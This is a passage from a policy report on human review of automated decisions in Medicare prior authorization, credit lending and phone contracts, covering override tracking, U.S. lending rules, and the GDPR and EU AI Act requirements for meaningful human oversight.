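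Staffing figures would help answer the question about time. Spending ten minutes on each of those 20,000 refusals would have taken the two companies about 3,300 clinician hours, or six or seven people working full time for the three months. They would have needed additional hours for the requests that clinicians reviewed and approved. CMS could use each company's payroll and refusal count to make the same calculation.

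Measuring how often clinicians disagree with the software requires knowing how many requests it marked for refusal and a clinician then approved. EFF's account of the records does not give that figure. In June 2026, members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeal rate, according to a letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026). Those figures would not show whether clinicians ever changed the outcome.

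The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's money, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that keeps the government funded expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could use the law that replaces it to try again.

### The case for automated review

Insurers and CMS make a reasonable case for using software, mostly for approvals. A program can match a complete request to published criteria in seconds and apply the same criteria to everyone. According to CMS, the insurance industry has pledged to approve most Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in real time by 2027 and to have a medical professional review every clinical denial.

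Automation could also give reviewers more time. Suppose a team has 50 clinician hours for 1,000 requests, or three minutes per request. If software safely approves 800 of them, the clinicians have 15 minutes for each of the rest. The benefit disappears if the company cuts the team to ten hours, because the clinicians again have three minutes per request, and only the difficult cases are left.

Some evidence suggests that the pilot reduces the care it targets. In a *JAMA* paper of October 2026, Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months. Relative to other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include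 but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

Some of the avoided procedures would have exposed patients to pain or infection for little benefit. But the study could not show how many were wasteful, and the effect faded between the first quarter and the second. It also could not show whether the effect came from good decisions or from inconvenience, since doctors may have postponed procedures or stopped requesting them. Data from Ohio might help explain the effect. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request there automatically until its software was ready. If use of the targeted services also fell in Ohio during that period, the review can't have been the reason.

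### What the law requires of the reviewer

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a growing body of state legislation on how health plans use AI. Most of it follows California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The main rules differ in how much they demand of the person who signs:

| Rule | What it requires before a medical refusal |
|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A physician or other competent licensed professional decides, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. |
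| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews the refusal. The insurer must consider the individual patient. |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make the refusal "wholly or partly". |
| Maryland, HB 820 (2025) | Software may not deny, delay or modify care, and insurers must review how their tools perform every quarter. |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (in force 2026) | AI may not be the sole basis for the refusal. |
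| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force 2026) | A medical director reviews each refusal individually, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. |

Nebraska's test is the easiest to pass, because a clinician who glances at the file and agrees has arguably supplied a second basis for the refusal. The Texas wording is much stricter but hard to enforce, because a physician who has seen the software's recommendation may not know whether it played a part in the decision. Arizona comes closest to requiring a real second opinion. The simplest way to show that medical directors had their own view would be to have them record it before they see the software's recommendation, but Arizona does not require this.

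In February 2024, CMS issued guidance to insurers that applied the Medicare Advantage rules to tools like nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but it can't end a patient's cover based on that prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient's condition first. A 1% target, if an insurer did enforce one, would be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

The state laws do not apply to all health coverage. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 does not govern the use of nH Predict there. The Lokken plaintiffs lost several of their claims for the same reason. SB 1120 also does not govern WISeR, which is part of Original Medicare, a federal program. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

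None of these rules sets a minimum review time per case. They mostly set deadlines. California gives insurers five business days for an ordinary request, and a WISeR company that answers late can lose quality points. Deadlines limit how long patients wait, but a company with too few clinicians can meet them by spending less time on each case. The European test of meaningful human involvement does include whether the reviewer had enough time to change the outcome.

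**Targets and pay.** The rules in the table also don't limit targets tied to a software prediction. The strongest protection on pay is an older federal rule under the Affordable Care Act, which covers most commercial health plans but not Medicare. It forbids insurers to base a claims reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denials. A bonus for each refusal would clearly break this rule. A target like the one in the Lokken complaint might not, because it formally rewards staff for matching a prediction, even if the prediction usually means less care than the patient's doctor ordered.

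## Lending: when staff may depart from the score

A lender loses money if it lends to someone who defaults, and it loses interest if it turns away someone who would have repaid. Lenders therefore have a reason to care whether their staff override credit scores wisely, whereas an insurer saves money when its reviewers wrongly refuse a request. But a lender's accounts show only the losses from defaults, not the interest it would have earned from good applicants it rejected.

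### Scores, cut-offs and the grey band

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender chooses a cut-off, which works like the operating point of a mammogram system, and normally approves applicants who score above it and rejects those below. Some lenders also send applications with scores near the cut-off to a loan officer, who looks at the rest of the application and decides.

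Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $9,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending is profitable as long as the chance of default is below

1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%,

so the sensible cut-off is the score at which about 10% of borrowers default.

Most small loan applications get no close human review. Fintech Takes, an industry newsletter, points out that products such as a $5,000 personal loan have run without meaningful human involvement for decades, because an employee's time would use up the profit. Human judgment matters more in exceptional cases and in business lending, where bank managers often have wide discretion to change a firm's risk score based on their reading of its accounts or on *soft information*, knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as how an owner explains a bad year.

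In the Open Risk Manual, a *low-side override* approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses one whose score is above it. The tracking advice in the table comes from *Model Management Best Practices* by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score.

| | Low-side override | High-side override |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve below the cut-off | Refuse above the cut-off |
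| Example | A long-standing customer with a thin credit file | An applicant whose stated income looks false |
| What the lender sees later | Whether the borrower repays | Nothing |
| How to track it | Follow repayment, and revise the override policy if necessary | Examine the reasons. If there are many such refusals, approve a small share and see how they repay |

### Mistakes that leave no record

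Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 7,000 score above the cut-off and 3,000 below it. Officers approve 300 of those below the cut-off and refuse 350 of those above it.

The score predicted that 20% of the 300 would default, but 12% did, so the officers evidently had useful information about these borrowers. The loans still lost money because 12% is above the break-even rate of 10%. The 264 good loans earned $264,000 and the 36 bad ones lost $324,000. The default rate on low-side overrides therefore needs to be compared with both the score's prediction, to see whether officers have useful information, and the break-even rate, to see whether acting on it makes money.

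The lender can't make this comparison for the 350 refusals, because its accounts would look the same whether all of these applicants would have repaid or all would have defaulted. An officer who refuses people on a whim therefore looks no worse than one who is good at spotting fraud. Retraining the model doesn't correct mistaken refusals either, if the training data include only loans the lender made. In breast screening, a cancer that a panel dismissed will usually come to light within a few years. A refused applicant may borrow elsewhere and appear in credit records, but that loan will be on different terms, and applicants whom every lender refuses leave no repayment record at all.

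The lender can get around this at a modest cost by approving a few of the refused applicants, as FICO suggests. Suppose the score puts their chance of default at 5%, while the officers think it is 20%. The lender approves 40 of the 350 at random. It should see about two defaults and make $20,000 if the score is right, or see about eight and lose $40,000 if the officers are right. That difference is large enough that 40 loans would usually show whose estimate is right. The choice has to be random because officers would otherwise tend to approve the applicants they doubted least. The lender should also exclude suspected fraud and people who plainly can't afford the loan, since a default harms the borrower too.

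### A slider for the credit limit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders can easily adjust a model's recommendation. The lenders were 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later (*trade credit*). All used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got an on-screen slider. It started at the recommended limit, and they could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommended limit. Neither group knew about the experiment.

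The slider also made overrides easier because moving it changed the limit on the Credit2B report itself, so the paperwork still matched the loan. Most of the lenders Costello and colleagues spoke to needed a report to document each loan, and many had employers who restricted how far they could depart from it. The experiment therefore compared easy overrides with harder ones. Departures from the model were already common, and across the sample the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average.

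Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so nobody knows how often lenders used it. Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. By their estimate, the gap between loan and recommendation grew 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. These lenders did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

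Over the next two months, the share of current balances that became overdue fell 13% more among lenders with the slider. Their loans also became less likely to end up with a debt collector, and their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit agency, improved by two or three more points out of 100. The 13% covers payments up to 30 days late, so it is weak evidence of how much money the lenders eventually lost. Trade credit avoids some of the missing-data problem, because a supplier who cuts a customer's limit usually still sells them something on credit and sees whether they pay.

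The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least data. The slider made no clear difference to payment by public companies or by private ones that were on social media. Among customers that many suppliers were competing for, lenders with the slider had more late payment than those without it.

The lenders may have accepted late payments on purpose. Future orders grew 68% more for lenders with the slider, and a supplier might reasonably put up with late payment to win a customer. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so a commercially sensible override could look like an error when judged by that measure alone. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports the same overall direction for risk and orders, although its abstract describes the effects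 as more pronounced in competitive markets and does not mention the late payments.

It is also uncertain whether private information explains the gains. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra adjustments fell mostly on newer customers, whom lenders had less time to get to know. Costello and colleagues' answer is that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. Sutherland suggests instead that the slider drew lenders' attention to credit limits they would otherwise have accepted without much thought. A researcher could test the two explanations by asking a third group to review each limit again without a slider.

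Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The team had not registered its analysis in advance, so its results for particular kinds of customer are less reliable than its overall results.

### Machines against underwriters in car loans

*Underwriting* means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which an automated system did this better than people. The lender was one of the ten largest in American car finance, according to the slides for the paper. The 2020 version of the paper covers 140,000 applications, randomly assigned to human underwriters or the automated system.

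The automated system's loans made 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had 6.8% fewer defaults. Both figures are relative, so if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the system's would have. The system's loans also carried higher interest rates, and some of the extra profit probably came from those rates rather than from choosing better borrowers.

Underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse on risky and complicated ones, where one might expect human judgement to be most useful. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, as they would if, for example, the underwriter's pay depended on how many loans went through.

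This does not contradict the slider experiment. The car lender replaced its underwriters in some cases, whereas the suppliers already had the model's answer and gained more freedom to depart from it. The suppliers also dealt directly with their customers. An underwriter who has never met the applicant and works from much the same file as the computer has little private knowledge to add, even when the file is difficult.

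The slider trial ended in early 2019, and the results of the car-loan experiment were out by 2020. Since then, better models and richer data have probably narrowed the range of cases in which an officer has useful information that the software lacks.

### When discretion adds information

The best recent evidence on soft information comes from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Its loan officers decided alone until 2020, an AI then decided alone until mid-2023, and since then officers have decided after seeing the AI's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, had access to the officers' notes on each case, including comments on business prospects, family support, referrals and the borrower's explanation of a lawsuit.

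Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their incentives conflicted with the company's or they had reached the limits of what they could process. Because this was not an experiment, the soft information may not have caused the extra profit. Officers may write more about clients they know well, and those clients may be better borrowers anyway.

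People may also help when the economy changes in ways that the model's data doesn't cover. Khoei asks why some lenders keep human underwriters if automation works so well, and proposes an answer based on American car loans from before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Lenders mostly automated decisions just above certain credit-score thresholds and used people more often just below them. Automated underwriting did better in stable times, but human underwriters did better once the pandemic began. Another possible explanation is that government relief payments helped the slightly weaker borrowers below the thresholds more. If the finding holds, a lender that dismisses its underwriters during a calm period may be less protected when conditions change.

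ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a third study, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. That suggests they had been deferring too much. The same encouragement could do harm at a lender whose officers already override too often.

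As in the thousand cases, an override probably adds information when the officer knows a fact that the model lacks, such as a new contract or a mistaken entry in a credit file, and adds noise when the officer is acting on a hunch. An officer who earns a commission on each loan may not be able to tell which kind of override they are making.

### Permitted reasons, second approvals and limits

Lenders can apply this distinction by listing the permitted reasons, but only if the reasons are specific. FICO advises lenders to eliminate reason codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". A code such as "income confirmed by employer" would be useful because an auditor can look for the confirmation and the lender can check whether such borrowers repay.

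Some regulators also require a named person to approve overrides. The Central Bank of Bahrain tells banks to identify who may approve an override of a model's rating and to track overridden cases separately. The Central Bank of the UAE requires the risk management function to review business lines' overrides before they take effect, and requires banks to report them to the board. It also forbids banks to ignore an approved model because its results are commercially unwelcome. A second approver is most useful when they don't gain from the sale, but the extra step will also discourage some good overrides.

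Numerical limits are cruder. According to an undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, "the word on the street" is that American examiners look more closely at lenders who override more than 10% of scores, though no written examination procedure contains this figure. Whether a lender exceeds such a limit also depends on which overrides and applicants it counts. In the example above, the 300 low-side overrides are 3% of all applicants but 10% of those below the cut-off. Both kinds of override together make up 6.5% of all applicants.

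### What American bank regulators now expect

Bank supervisors in the United States used to give specific advice on overrides. In its guidance on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had seen. Later guidance on model risk (OCC, 2011) told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out.

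The 2011 guidance also said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant the model needed revision. If officers keep approving people with thin credit files who then repay, the lender should try to build what the officers know into the model. FICO similarly advises lenders to find out whether an underwriter who often overrides the score misunderstands it or has noticed that the model is getting worse.

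Neither piece of guidance is still in force. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 text. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The new guidance does not mention overrides. It describes sound practice more generally, such as comparing a model's output with what later happened, documenting exceptions and listening to the people who use the model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

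The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, although the regulators expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. It may apply to a bank's credit score but not to a language model that summarises the same application for the loan officer. In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. For now, a bank that records the reasons for overrides and tracks the results does so because it is useful or because another law requires the records.

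### The true reason for a refusal

One such law does bind lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people whom a lender refuses a right to the specific reasons. In its CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says these must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the source of the reasons depends on where the application failed:

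| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the score, and the lender refused on that basis | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score, but an officer refused | The factors the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them |
| The score fell in a grey band, and an officer then refused | Both |

A high-side override belongs in the middle row. Suppose an applicant passes the score, but the officer refuses the loan because the applicant's job looks insecure. The lender can't send a standard letter listing the weakest parts of the applicant's score, because those weren't why it refused. The letter has to give the officer's real reason, preferably recorded at the time. The lender could audit this cheaply by comparing the letters with the override log, since any mismatch means that at least one of them is wrong.

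The grey band is harder to handle because an officer who has seen a mediocre score may not know how much it influenced them. Physicians may have the same problem under the Texas law on insurance denials. In both cases, it would help if reviewers recorded their own view before seeing the system's output.

The applicant learns fairly little from the letter. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB also thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant can use the letter to correct a wrong address or an old debt, but could not easily discover from it that an officer had overruled a passing score. European law goes further in one respect, by restricting refusals based on an automated score alone.

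### Who gets the exceptions

A score that treats everyone alike can still lead to discrimination if officers make exceptions for some people and not for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term *selective adherence* for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants in a Dutch experiment with 904 people did this to a similar extent whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

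The effect did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits, and they suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert. Selective adherence is therefore a plausible risk in lending, but the experiments do not show that loan officers behave this way.

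A lender that looks only at total override rates could miss unequal treatment. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have identical scores, and officers override ten decisions in each. In one group, nine overrides are approvals and one is a refusal. In the other, one is an approval and nine are refusals. Both groups have an override rate of 10%, but the favoured group ends up with 16 more loans. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, by the compliance company Asurity, advises lenders to test low-side and high-side overrides separately. It also advises them to compare the size of exceptions as well as their number, since two groups could receive the same number of exceptions on very different terms.

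Repayment is another check on low-side overrides. If borrowers from one group default much less often than others after an exception, officers may have demanded more of them before granting it. As with the Swedish screening panels, though, averages alone don't prove this.

Studies of American mortgages have long found that lenders refuse Black applicants more often than white ones, even after accounting for observable differences in credit history and earnings. The causes can include the officer, the model or facts missing from the data. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) help to separate these causes by using data on both the lenders' decisions and the recommendations of automated systems that ignore race. Minority applicants were less likely to get the automated approval, and tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to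 the property's value. Measurable risk explained most of the gap in refusals. Risks the researchers could not observe directly seemed to account for some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points.

This leaves limited room for biased overrides in recent American mortgage lending as a whole, but they could still occur at particular lenders or branches, or in business loans, where officers have more discretion. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite several studies in which automation reduced discrimination. Decisions in Lu's experiment also became fairer when officers questioned the AI more, so removing officers is not the only remedy.

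American lenders now have less legal reason to look for such patterns. Under the old Regulation B, a practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful even if nobody intended it (*disparate impact*). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that a rule published in April, which took effect on July 21, 2026, removed this test. Deliberately denying exceptions to applicants because of their race remains illegal, but according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB now focuses on direct evidence of intent. Override logs rarely contain such evidence, because an officer who favours some applicants, perhaps without realising it, will write "stable employment" for those who get the exception and make no entry for the others.

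Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lending models have sued to overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. If the court restores the old standard, a lender that stopped testing its overrides by group could have no records for this period.

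## A refused phone contract and the European rules on human review

Phone companies use credit scores too. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She tried to find out why, and her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It ruled in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where she is called CK.

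The Austrian data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain its reasoning to CK. The agency said its method was a trade secret and went to court, where it lost in October 2019. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the judges did not accept this as an explanation of her score. The agency gave CK nothing further, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, so she sued again.

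The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed a contradiction. The agency had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal seemed to have found that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. Anyone at the operator who saw both results would have had reason to question the refusal. The judgment doesn't specify whether CK was already a customer, but if she was, the operator also had her payment record. Nothing in the judgment indicates that anyone at the operator reviewed the case.

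### What the customer must be told

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an automated decision about them. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had used the formula.

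The CJEU ruled that, however complex its method, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. If the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the agency must also explain the difference.

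The court added that it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a customer has 44 points and needs 50. Any one of these changes would have got her the contract:

- a year at her current address instead of five months (10 more points);
- no unpaid bill on her record (8 more);
- being ten years older (7 more).

The judgment doesn't settle which changes a company has to mention, and the choice could matter a lot. An agency could truthfully mention only her age, which would give her nothing to dispute. If it mentioned the bill, she could check whether the bill was hers.

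Even so, such an answer is more useful than the American letter to a refused borrower, which only has to name the factors. The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. An employee who has to reconsider a decision also needs to understand it.

The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the country's financial services trade association about the judgment the following month.

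### Who gets to see a trade secret

A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

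This arrangement lets somebody independent check whether the stated method produces the score, even if the customer never sees the formula. But the process is slow. In CK's dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, more than five years passed between her first court victory and the CJEU's ruling, which the Vienna court still had to apply to her case. Few people will litigate for that long, so companies may rarely face this kind of check.

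### When the score is already the decision

CK's right to an explanation applies to decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. This article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
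- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" suggests that a company could avoid the rule by having an employee sign every refusal. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made this harder. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

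The CJEU held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

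This means that if a loan officer nearly always follows a low score, the agency that produced the score has made an automated decision, even though the officer signs the refusal. That decision is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the agency must be able to explain how it reached the score.

The court did not set a percentage at which lending decisions follow the score too closely. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score, so a lender whose staff use scores differently might get a different ruling.

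A high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate. A bank could test how much the score influences its officers by giving them old applications with the score altered. If they refused 97% of the files when the score was low and 12% of the same files when it was high, the score would account for the whole difference of 85 percentage points, because nothing else had changed. Some difference is reasonable, since a score is evidence. The most useful test files would therefore contain a decisive fact that the score doesn't reflect, such as proof that an unpaid debt belongs to somebody else. If officers still refused those applicants because of a low score, their review would be adding nothing.

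### What counts as a real reviewer

European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement or holding a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has told organisations that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, not apply it routinely.

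Hamburg's data protection commissioner responded to the SCHUFA judgment on the day it came out. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the commissioner saw a parallel between credit agencies and AI systems that prepare decisions for people. In the commissioner's view, the person with the final say needs expertise and enough time to question the machine's proposal.

These tests would rule out many of the reviewers in this report. Adam Hart had the relevant fact but not the authority. An employee in a phone shop might have the authority but wouldn't know why the credit agency had marked a customer down. An insurance reviewer with hundreds of files to clear might have the information and the authority but not the time. But as with the FDA's criterion for independent review, a company can pass all these tests without showing that its reviewers catch any errors.

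Companies can also choose when a person gets involved. Suppose 10,000 applicants a year get a low score. An employee who spends one minute on each file will need about 167 hours and probably change very little. If the company instead refuses them automatically and 2% object, a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each of those 200 cases and need only 67 hours. Review on request takes less staff time and is more thorough, but a company can use it only if an exception in Article 22 allows the automatic refusal. Like appeals against insurance denials, it also doesn't help people who never object.

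### Britain's changed rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to rewrite the part on automated decisions. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

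The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. A reviewer who accepts credit scores without examining them would therefore probably not count in Britain either. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

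The legal consequence of sham review now differs between the EU and Britain. In the EU, a company whose reviewers turn out to be a formality may have broken a prohibition. In Britain, it must offer the safeguards, which it could have done without employing those reviewers. British companies therefore have less reason to pay for either sham or real reviews. Whether customers are worse off depends mostly on the quality of the review they can request.

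### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 22 of the GDPR is about the person affected by a decision, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, with its strictest requirements applying to uses that it classes as *high-risk*. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also enable those people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

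The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and notice when it malfunctions. An overall accuracy figure would hardly be enough. A loan officer might need to know, for example, that a score is unreliable for people who recently moved to the country.

The clause on **remaining aware of automation bias** applies in particular to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. Awareness is a low standard, and even training did not make wrong advice harmless for the physicians in Lahore. A developer could arguably satisfy the clause with a warning, even if nobody reads it.

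The clause on interpreting the output correctly mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account. Written reasons did harm in the experiment on health-innovation proposals, which is a reason to test such tools before using them.

The overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the most important clause for an individual case. Melissa Beebe, who needed a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, would have had a stronger position under it. However, a developer can only provide a way to override the system. It can't stop an employer from punishing people for overriding it, as the Lokken plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth did.

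The overseer must be able to **stop the system** with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". This helps when the whole system is performing badly, as when Kelly and colleagues found that their AI was recalling far too many women. For a credit-scoring system, somebody has to decide beforehand what "safe" means, because if the system refuses every application once halted, the lender is protected but the applicants are harmed.

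The clauses specify what a reviewer must be able to do but not how well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining when oversight is "effective" remains difficult. One practical measure would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If a lender added 50 wrong recommendations to the normal workload and its staff caught 30, their true detection rate would probably be between 46% and 74%. This rough estimate would be more useful to a regulator than a description of the screen reviewers use.

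### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a bank or phone company that only checks whether a customer's face matches their passport photo. Police, border and asylum authorities are also exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

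Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 900 are false. Each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches and correctly confirms 95% of the true ones. A single checker would let through 90 false matches and 95 true ones. If two checkers both had to confirm each match, and their mistakes were independent, they would let through only nine false matches but lose about five more true ones. If one checker copied the other, 90 false matches would get through again.

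The benefit therefore depends on the two checkers working "separately". Much of the protection would disappear if the second checker could see the first one's opinion, as second readers in NHS breast screening often can. The rule also settles disagreements between the checkers without arbitration, because nobody may act on a match that either of them rejects.

### What firms that use these systems must do

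The Act calls such firms *deployers*. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the developer's instructions, make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative, and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. The article doesn't mention time, although support could reasonably include it.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk covered by the Act, they must tell the developer and the regulator and suspend its use. They must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

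Firms using the system have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. That is a short time for judging whether an override was right. A customer with a two-year phone contract might stop paying after a year, by which time the operator could have deleted the record of the score. Automatic logs may also omit the reviewer's first judgement. A firm that wants to know how well its reviewers perform will have to record more than the minimum and, where privacy law allows, keep the records longer.

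Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial law, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

### Which uses the Act covers, and from when

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out the four that concern essential services. Applied to the kinds of decision in this report, their wording suggests the following:

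| Use | Does the list cover it? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Credit check for a phone contract | Apparently, since the wording is not limited to banks |
| Credit for a company | No, the entry covers only natural persons |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit entry excludes it |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Deciding claims on private health insurance | Not mentioned |
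| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare | Yes, if done by or for a public authority |
| Evaluating and classifying emergency calls | Yes |

A European equivalent of nH Predict might therefore be high-risk if a public health scheme used it, but perhaps not if a private insurer used it to decide claims. The Act also lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, which could include parts of a phone network.

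Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they perform only a *preparatory task*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret this exemption narrowly. Pointing an employee to relevant data could be preparatory, but a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and does not qualify. An article on Mondaq adds that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision that a person genuinely reviews.

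These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which can include mammogram software, the date is August 2, 2028.

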